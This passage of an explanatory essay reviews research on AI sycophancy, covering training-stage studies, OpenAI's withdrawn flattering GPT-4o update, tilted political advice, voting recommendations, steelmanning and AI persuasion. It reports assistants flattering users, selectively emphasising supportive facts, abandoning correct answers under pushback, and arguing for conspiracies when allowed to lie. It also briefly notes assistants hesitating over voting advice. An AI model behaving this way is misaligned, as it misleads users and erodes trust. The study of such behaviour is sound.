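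They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy also increased while others decreased. Rewarding accuracy probably does less to offset sycophancy on contested questions, where neither answer is plainly wrong.

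### Agreement before preference training

If raters were the only cause, models would not favour the user's view until preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. The researchers reused the test by Perez and colleagues and counted how often each version agreed with the invented user. A score of 50% means the model agreed and disagreed equally often.

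| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three base models agreed with the user more than 70% of the time. Preference training added seven points for Tülu 3, two for OLMo 3 and none for SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest increase came later, during reinforcement learning built around answers that a program can check. On two other sycophancy tests, preference training raised the score in only two of six cases.

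These results weaken the claim that human raters cause assistants to take the user's side, but they don't disprove it. The models are small, and larger models wrote many of the examples used for their supervised fine-tuning. Those larger models had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have influenced the smaller models indirectly.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3, finding that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Most of the effect came from pairs in which a stronger model had written the preferred answer and a weaker model the rejected one. The more sycophantic the stronger model was compared with the weaker one, the more sycophantic OLMo 3 became. Preference training can therefore teach a model to agree with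 users even if no rater has favored agreement.

Base models may agree with users simply because they are trained to predict text. Articles that use the phrase "government price-fixing" usually oppose the minimum wage, and those that use "starvation wages" usually support it. A model that has learned to continue such articles will link each camp's vocabulary with its conclusions, even without any training to please users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that this explains the effects of loaded words, and that preference training explains the effects of user biographies. Their experiment can't separate the two causes, but repeating it on base models would help.

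Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested base models, though on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far it moved the model towards B. A professor's statement moved every base model further than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. However, "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Some apparent deference may therefore come from the prompt merely mentioning an answer.

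Later training made models more likely to give in when users object. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and up to about half of those they had held most firmly. The change began during supervised fine-tuning. If the same holds for contested questions, an assistant that sides with an organiser who mentions the union is mostly following a habit from text prediction, while one that gives in when the organiser objects learned to do so in later training.

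Yao and colleagues also explain why some answers are easier to change. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it outweighs that answer's lead over the alternative, and the lead is presumably small on contested questions. This would fit the finding in *AI Pandering* that ChatGPT held firm on vaccines but hedged for some users about illegal voting. It also fits the calculation above, in which training has little effect on a model that starts out almost certain.

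### Memory supplies more cues

A memory feature can strengthen all of these tendencies by giving the assistant more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users and measured how often the models agreed with a claim they should have corrected or qualified. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by about 7 percentage points.

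Sociable conversation may make a model more agreeable, whatever it reveals about the user's views. Inappropriate agreement also rose when the models saw an earlier conversation with a different invented user, whereas long analytical text reduced it slightly. When Jain and colleagues gave models artificial conversations that didn't come from the user, Llama 4 Scout became 15 percentage points more likely to miss the user's wrongdoing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 points more likely.

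Stored conversations are a less reliable guide to the user's camp. In the study by Jain and colleagues, students rated Claude Sonnet 4's guesses about their politics at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies want people to like their products, and in April 2025 this led OpenAI to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April. OpenAI said the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

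OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

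The review before launch is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update largely because a small user trial went well, and later called this decision "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI mentions user approval and usage patterns but not revenue, so the episode doesn't show that it pursued sycophancy for profit. But a company that releases whatever users like in trials will tend to select agreeable models even if nobody there wants them. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to gain from the engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risks.

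GPT-4o's problem was general flattery and emotional validation, not accommodation of political camps. Accommodation might be harder to detect through user feedback, because an organiser who gets a slightly slanted account of the minimum wage may think it's a good answer and press thumbs-up.

### An adviser that values both accuracy and pleasing the listener

Users who know about an assistant's tilt might be able to correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) examines this possibility with a formal economic model. In the model, an AI adviser knows more than its listener about some fact that affects the listener's interests, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. The adviser values both accuracy and how well off the listener believes they are, so it has a reason to tilt its advice towards what the listener would like to be true.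 Sophisticated listeners understand this incentive, while naive ones underestimate it.

A sophisticated listener can correct for the predictable part of the tilt. If the assistant always understated job losses to the organiser by two percentage points, the organiser could add them back. But Egorov and Sonin find that the adviser also makes its messages less responsive to the facts, so even a sophisticated listener learns less.

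A made-up example shows why this loss is harder to undo. Suppose job losses are equally likely to be small or large. The assistant tells the organiser "small" whenever they are small, but also half the time when they are large. An organiser who knows this and hears "small" can correctly work out that the answer has a two-in-three chance of being true. An honest assistant would have settled the question, but the organiser can't recover the missing information because this assistant can give the same answer whether losses are small or large.

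A naive organiser treats the answer "small" as certain. If the assistant leans the other way for the shop owner, then half the time naive users from the two camps will end up certain of opposite things. Egorov and Sonin's model likewise predicts that naive listeners will mistake accommodation for information and become more polarised.

According to the model, political distortion matters most when a person's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. The familiar worry about echo chambers instead concerns people who already believe what they want to believe. In the made-up example, suppose the organiser's existing evidence makes small losses 90% likely. The assistant can mislead the organiser only when losses are large, and does so in half of those cases, or 5% of the time. If the organiser still hopes for small losses but the evidence makes them only 20% likely, the same assistant misleads the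 organiser 40% of the time, and a naive organiser who hears "small" goes from 20% confidence to certainty. An adviser probably also has more to gain from tilting its answer here, since the organiser expects bad news.

In the model, people who know more about the subject receive more informative and less tilted advice. Greater awareness of the tilt helps people interpret the advice, but it can also make the advice worse.

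Real assistants only partly fit this model. Preference training comes close to giving them both aims, because raters reward accuracy and agreement together. But an assistant that continues in the user's vocabulary out of habit isn't weighing anyone's welfare. Egorov and Sonin suggest measuring how much an AI responds to the facts by varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. The identity-swap tests described earlier mostly don't separate the two, since a label such as "conservative Republican" implies both preferences and beliefs.

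Some evidence suggests that accommodation need not polarise people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), using AI made participants' choices less polarised on average and improved their accuracy on objective tasks. Participants may have allowed for the AI's sycophancy when interpreting its advice, or the useful information it gave them may have outweighed the sycophancy. Both explanations fit Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a tilted answer can still be informative.

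## When is adapting to the user's camp good service, and when does it mislead?

An assistant can adapt a great deal to a user's camp without misleading anyone. Suppose the union organiser and the shop owner both ask about a higher minimum wage. The assistant can use a care home's rota as its example for the organiser and a shop's payroll for the owner. The owner probably doesn't need profit margins explained, and the organiser doesn't need an explanation of collective bargaining. The assistant can also advise the organiser on protecting members' hours after an increase, and the owner on absorbing the cost without closing.

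The assistant should present the same claims as fact to the organiser and the owner, with the same confidence. It should also give both the same serious objections, meaning those that could reasonably change a person's mind. If it describes the estimated job losses from California's fast-food minimum wage only as a percentage to the organiser and only as a number of jobs to the owner, it tells both the truth but leaves them with different impressions of the same finding.

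Using a camp's vocabulary can be harmless, as when an assistant talks about priors to a Bayesian. But some words contain a claim, and an assistant that repeats "government price-fixing" to the owner or "starvation wages" to the organiser seems to accept a judgment that the other side disputes. It can instead put the phrase in quotation marks or use a plainer one.

### The case for adapting

The best argument for adapting is that people are entitled to pursue their own aims, and an adviser who quietly substitutes different ones is doing a bad job. A financial adviser rightly asks how much risk a client can bear before recommending an investment. The answers to many contested questions also depend partly on the user's values. Whether the organiser should support a particular increase depends partly on how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs, which no estimate can settle. An assistant that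 gives everyone the same recommendation must therefore be using somebody's values, possibly those of its developer or of the people who rated its training answers.

Such advice is safest in conditional form. The assistant can tell the organiser that the case for an increase is stronger if higher pay matters most, and weaker if keeping inexperienced workers in a job matters more. The organiser can then see how the conclusion depends on what they value.

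Some questions ask for an answer from within a particular camp. A Catholic who asks "What does my church teach about IVF?" wants Catholic teaching, and a Methodist who asks the same question wants Methodist teaching. The answers should differ, and an atheist could check both. The assistant would be pandering to the Catholic only if it distorted the teaching, for instance by saying that the Church leaves the matter open when it opposes IVF. A frequentist who asks how to analyse a drug trial should likewise get a frequentist analysis, but the assistant should also mention if a reasonable prior would change the conclusion.

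Respect for autonomy is a much weaker reason to guess users' values than to follow the ones they state. Members of a camp want different things, and models often misjudge a user's politics even with the user's chat history. When advice depends on a value the user hasn't stated, the assistant can ask.

### What is wrong with a tilted answer

Selective emphasis can deceive people even when every sentence is true. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann measured how selective a typical chatbot is. They listed the considerations on each side of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest or whether to support a policy, then checked which ones the chatbot mentioned to people who had said which way they were leaning. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

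A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a policy has as many considerations for it as against it, all equally strong, and each one doubles the odds for its side. Someone who starts at 50% and hears four on each side stays there. Someone who hears five for and three against, which is close to the proportion in the experiment, ends up at odds of four to one, or 80%. Someone who hears the opposite selection ends up at 20%, even though neither has heard anything false. The calculation assumes that listeners treat what they hear as a fair sample, which real users may not do.

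Every answer has to leave something out, so whether an omission is fair depends mainly on the reason for it. An assistant advising the owner of a hardware shop can skip the funding of care homes, because the topic has no bearing on the owner's problem. But it would be unfair to leave out the studies that found few job losses just because the owner would dislike them.

Another objection is that two users come away with different facts, as when ChatGPT hedged about illegal voting for some users and not others. The chatbots that Bisbee and colleagues tested also recommended different news sources to characters with different politics, so the gap could widen after the conversation ended. Newspapers have always given their readers different facts too, but people usually know the politics of the newspaper they buy. The organiser and the owner open the same app and may not suspect any bias. *Sycophantic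 AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

Critics also point to scale, since one system can repeat the same tilt in millions of conversations. About half of American adults use chatbots, and around four in ten use them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). But scale is at least as much of a problem for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, because a wrong answer then pushes everyone in the same direction, while accommodation pushes organisers and owners in opposite directions. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) points out that even a small group of voters who consult chatbots could decide a close election, where a uniform error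 would be the greater danger. Accommodation does harm by making it harder for people in different camps to argue productively, because each has reason to think the facts are on their side.

### What agreement does to people

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts, not politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares the people who received agreement with those who received disapproval.

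| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those whose assistant had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had agreed. Yet people rated the agreeing replies as better and said they were more likely to use the same assistant again. Many called an assistant "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed them.

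These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary agreeable assistant compared with a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap therefore combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism, and the experiments can't separate them.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of politics by Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 participants. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, others with one that questioned those views, and others with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Another 1,019 people took part in a similar experiment with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal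 healthcare. Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect.

Their final experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most useful for deciding what an assistant may adapt. It separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, and validation explained most of the enjoyment. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour. Evidence from both politics and personal conflicts therefore suggests that substance does more harm than manner. Tone can still do harm, because people may return more often to an assistant they enjoy and hear more of its one-sided facts.

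Ordinary assistants may have little effect on political attitudes in a short chat. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on attitudes, while versions told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. In their own experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Most of the decisions were about money, risk or fairness, although one concerned a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Despite its tilt, the chatbot reduced polarisation, bringing the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would increase polarisation.

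This doesn't show that the tilt is harmless. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, most of the benefit disappeared, and choices were about as far apart as with no chatbot. A tilted adviser therefore seems better than none in these tasks, and a less tilted one better still, though they did not test an adviser with no tilt. The more sycophantic version was also less popular. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants were choosing between agreement and disapproval, while these participants were comparing an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one.

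Short experiments can also miss harm that builds up. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can grow increasingly certain of something false, as the AI confirms a hunch and the user returns with a bolder version. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), which asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule, provides some experimental evidence that AI can reinforce a mistaken hunch. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the results show that using AI may make people more inclined to look for confirmation of what they already think.

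### Voters who ask whom to vote for

Voting advice is a hard case because it depends on the voter's values and on many facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) reports that Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups and strategic options, and said she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

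By the standard above, Claude was right to adopt Taylor's aim, which she had stated openly. Whether a vote for Bass was the best way to achieve it was a prediction about how other people would vote. A Pratt supporter who asked about the race should have received the same prediction, with the same warning about its uncertainty. (In the event, Bass and Raman both advanced and Pratt lost.)

Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Georgia, asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. It hesitated until he told it to use voting records, then suggested Brad Raffensperger. Johnson said, "I am not sure that everything was correct." Like a question about what a church teaches, his question should get the same answer whoever asks it, including a socialist who wants to know which candidate to avoid.

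His doubt was reasonable, because assistants can adopt a voter's values and still match them to the wrong party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. The prompts did not mention a party or a social group. They then scored how well each party fitted each voter:

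fit = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

Suppose a voter is two points from a party on an issue with importance 5, and six points away on an issue with importance 1. The party scores −(2 × 5 + 6 × 1), or −16. A party with the two distances reversed scores −32, so it is a worse match.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that fitted their views better than the one they had voted for. It risked a worse fit in just over 10% of cases. The voters who gained most had little interest in politics or little formal education, and conventional voting-advice websites tend not to reach these groups. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a model based on experts' placement of the parties did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. Atkinson and Saproza accept that three issues can't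 capture everything that matters to a voter, but both models used the same three.

The Dutch data protection authority found worse results a year earlier. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), one of the same two parties ranked first in more than 56% of its tests. Some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Both the German and the Dutch results look more like ordinary errors about what the parties stand for, or about how to weigh a voter's answers, than like flattery. An assistant that never accommodated anyone could make the same errors.

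Refusing to help also has a downside. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it is important to ask what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A Baltimore voter in the same article said his research took one hour with Claude, compared with about 20 for the previous election, and he checked some of the links. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* includes a good prompt for this. It states the writer's politics, then asks for each candidate's biography, policies and endorsements, the main differences between them, and finally advice. The answer should be the same for every voter except for the advice, which should depend on the voter's declared values.

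### An open choice of perspectives

The political scientist Andrew Hall suggests that assistants let users choose a political perspective openly instead of inferring one. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines a user who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The assistant infers from earlier chats that the user cares about trans inclusion, so it gives the best case against restrictions. It leaves out the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted and data suggesting that some treatments may be harmful. Hall argues that this information might not change the user's mind but would help the user talk to people who disagree.

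Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, built a simple prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of ideological perspectives. He also describes three ways to add this choice to a commercial chatbot. The assistant could offer a partisan analysis after its normal answer, though few users might accept. It could show two perspectives side by side, though users might find this tiresome and someone would have to choose the two. Or it could let users select a perspective before asking anything, which Hall worries could leave them in echo chambers.

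That worry applies to any menu, because people may always pick their own side. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them, but they did not have the choice that Hall's prototype offers. Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gives some reason for hope. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Hall accepts that people may still choose differently in the moment.

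An organiser who always picks the labour perspective from a menu knows that the answers are slanted but can't tell which objections are missing. The menu would work better if the assistant used the same facts for every perspective and answered the most serious objection to each. Showing two perspectives side by side helps more, since users see the other case without having to choose it. This might work particularly well for disputes about method. For example, an assistant could analyse a drug trial using both Bayesian and frequentist methods, so that a statistician who trusted only one would still see whether the other gave a different answer.

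## Should the assistant put the strongest case for the other side?

An assistant should put the strongest case for the other side whenever a user asks for it. Otherwise, it should usually mention the most serious objection in a sentence or two and let the user decide whether to hear more. A longer answer often requires guessing which side the user is on, and recent experiments suggest that AI can persuade people whether or not its claims are accurate.

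### Mill, Rapoport and Caplan

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "he who knows only his own side of the case ..." He thought that in politics, morals and religion, three-quarters of the argument for any disputed opinion consists of answering the arguments for its rivals. In his view, people who don't know those arguments have no good reason to prefer their own opinion and should suspend judgment. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say for the wrong side.

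Mill also thought people should hear the opposing case in its most persuasive form from those who believe it, not just from their own teachers, who present it along with refutations. He recommended imagining opponents, and giving them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find, only when an important truth has no real ones. An assistant is more like the devil's advocate than the believer. But the minimum wage has real supporters and opponents, so an assistant that followed Mill would also point the shop owner to what union organisers have written, and the organiser to what employers have written.

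The game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed the ethics of debate in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). Most people know his advice from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote his own version from memory, as the online article *Rapoport's Rules* explains. In Dennett's version, a critic should first restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list any points of agreement and mention anything the opponent has taught them before criticising. Dennett, in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, concedes that critics can't always earn such thanks but says they should try. The critic can judge the restatement by the opponent's reaction, but when the owner asks an assistant for the union's case, no organiser is there to say that the summary is wrong.

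In a 2011 post at Econlib, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed an Ideological Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Someone passes by describing a camp's view so well that its members take them for one of their own. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Krugman's examples included fierce opponents of Keynesian economics who, he said, could not even explain a Keynesian argument. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

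The judges have to come from the camp being imitated. As one reader of Caplan's post pointed out, a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. Another reader gave the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod as a real example of someone who passes. MacLeod, whom the reader describes as a Trotskyite, creates libertarian characters who argue so convincingly that the Libertarian Futurist Society has given his novels its annual award.

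Caplan considered passing the Ideological Turing Test a sign of objectivity and wisdom. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* reasons that an opponent who can pass for an advocate presumably understands the idea as an advocate does. This inference makes sense for people, who rarely master a view they reject without listening to those who hold it. It is weaker for a language model, which has learned from huge amounts of writing by both camps and can imitate either. If a model passes, users can trust its description of the camp, but they learn little about its judgment.

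### The best argument and the opponents' own argument

Mill wanted opposing arguments to be sincere and as persuasive as possible, but the most persuasive argument for a position, often called a steelman, may not be the one its supporters believe. Suppose a Bayesian asks for the best case for a frequentist analysis of a drug trial. The assistant could say that the result is often close to what a Bayesian would get from a prior that favours no particular answer. That might be the argument most likely to convince a Bayesian, but few frequentists would recognise it as theirs. They would be more likely to say that their method limits how often regulators approve useless drugs.

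Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), argues that people use steelmen too much. He says that what someone believes is a factual question, and that replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes it harder to understand the person or notice the mistake. He quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that if people have no good argument, it is false to pretend they do. Bensinger would rather people tried to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, by which he means getting the other person's beliefs and reasoning right, without necessarily copying their jargon.

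Yudkowsky's point matters most when a camp denies a settled fact. An assistant asked to steelman people who deny that humans contribute to global warming might argue that cutting emissions costs too much. That argument is serious, but it addresses a different question, and the user would come away thinking that these people accept the science and dislike the policy.

Some of Bensinger's readers defended steelmanning in the comments on *ITT passing and civility are good charity is bad*. One said the main reason to read an opposing philosophy paper is to find out whether its conclusions are right, so a critic should address any good argument close to the paper's own, even if the paper missed it. Another described arguing for more than an hour with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with a predictable world. Only at the end did the religious person reveal that they had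 half agreed all along, since they believed both that people have free will and that God knows the future. An early attempt at a steelman would have saved them most of the hour.

Whether the strongest case for the other side is more useful than the case its supporters usually make depends on the question. An organiser who asks whether to support a $20 minimum wage needs the best argument against it, whoever thought of it. An organiser who asks why a business owner opposes it needs the owner's reasons, and the best study of job losses won't help if the owner simply thinks the state has no right to interfere. An assistant can give both if it labels them, for example by saying what opponents usually argue and then adding a stronger argument that fewer of them make.

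Developers don't always separate making the strongest case for a view from describing it as its holders would. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and equates this with passing the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support". The frequentist example shows how an answer could make the strongest case and still fail that test.

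### When the user asks for it

Most objections to steelmanning don't apply when the user asks for it. A business owner who asks for a union's best case before negotiating with it knows that the answer will be one-sided. The assistant is adopting a perspective at the user's request, and it should give the same case to anyone else who asks.

The quality of the case may still depend on the side. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates in three countries. In all three, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right, even when told to be truthful. If ordinary assistants have the same weakness, a left-wing user who asks for the other side's case will get a less reliable answer than a right-wing user will.

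Requests to argue for a false claim are harder. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. When its instructions allowed lying, the AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against. But telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. An assistant can therefore explain why people find a debunked theory convincing if it sticks to true claims and includes the evidence against the theory.

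### When nobody asks

The main argument for presenting the other side's strongest case unasked is that users can't request an objection they have never heard of. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 Americans used a chatbot to learn about obscure political topics. About 80% of their first questions asked what the topic was. Some participants later asked about pros and cons, but the rest relied on the chatbot to bring them up. A union organiser who has never considered that employers might cut hours instead of jobs will not ask about hours. If the union wins its pay increase and members then lose shifts, the assistant will have harmed them by not raising the possibility.

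But unrequested arguments can be patronising. Most organisers have heard many times that minimum wages destroy jobs, and one who wants help with a leaflet doesn't need to hear it again. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered chatbots highly biased when the chatbots challenged them. One of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude on is the view that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives.

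The assistant may also be wrong about which side the user is on. If it assumes that shop owners oppose a higher minimum wage, it will lecture a shop owner who already supports one on the case for it. Models often misjudge users' politics even when given their chat histories. Arguing against the views an assistant assumes from a user's label therefore risks the same stereotyping as pandering to those views.

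A more serious problem is that rival users still get different answers. An assistant that always argues back gives the organiser the case against an increase and the owner the case for it. An identity-swap test would detect this stance shift as it does with accommodation, but in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5 already did something like this when it moved away from users' stated opinions.

An assistant that argues against each user's view can bring people closer together while misleading one of them. Suppose the organiser is 80% confident that a certain increase would help low-paid workers, and the owner is 20% confident. The assistant moves each of them by 15 points, to 65% and 35%. They now disagree less, but the assistant would have moved them the same way regardless of the evidence. If the evidence strongly favours the increase, the assistant has left the owner better informed but misled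 the organiser.

The assistant can avoid most of these problems by responding to the claim instead of the camp. If its answer leans towards an increase, everyone who gets that answer should also get the strongest objection to it. The assistant can point out a weak argument whichever camp the user belongs to. The user's task can also be a reason to raise an objection. An organiser drafting a speech will need to answer the employer, so the assistant can mention that the employer may threaten to cut hours, and it can offer to help with a reply. This takes one sentence and doesn't require guessing what the organiser believes.

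### How people react to opposing views

Some evidence suggests that exposure to opposing views can backfire. In a field experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, though the change was not statistically significant.

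Conversations with AI have mostly had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that a chatbot can respond to what a particular person thinks, while a stream of posts can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, in experiments in four countries, chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice conversations under three conditions. In two, the effect was larger for people who had initially disagreed with the model, and in the third the difference was not significant.

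An assistant doesn't need to hide that it is arguing against a user's view. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 9 points when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and by about 12 when they framed the conversation as a debate. Neither drop was detectably different from the drop in the standard conversation. The AI was much less persuasive when it couldn't use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This is encouraging for questions of fact, but the evidence on conspiracy theories mostly supports one side, and facts may be less persuasive when camps disagree about values.

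Changing people's views is not always good, however. Fisher and colleagues had secretly instructed the chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to take a liberal or conservative line with some participants. In a second task, participants acted as mayors dividing leftover money among four public services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. People who noticed the bias seemed just as influenced, although the researchers did not randomise who noticed.

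An assistant that presents only the other side's case is a biased chatbot for that user. The participants did not know they were hearing one side, so an assistant should at least tell users when it is giving only the strongest case for one side. But Fisher and colleagues' result on people who noticed the bias suggests that such a label may not protect users much, so including the best reply as well would be safer.

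### An assistant that argues better than people do

Newer models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

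| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI was particularly good at converting opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

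Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. How much they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

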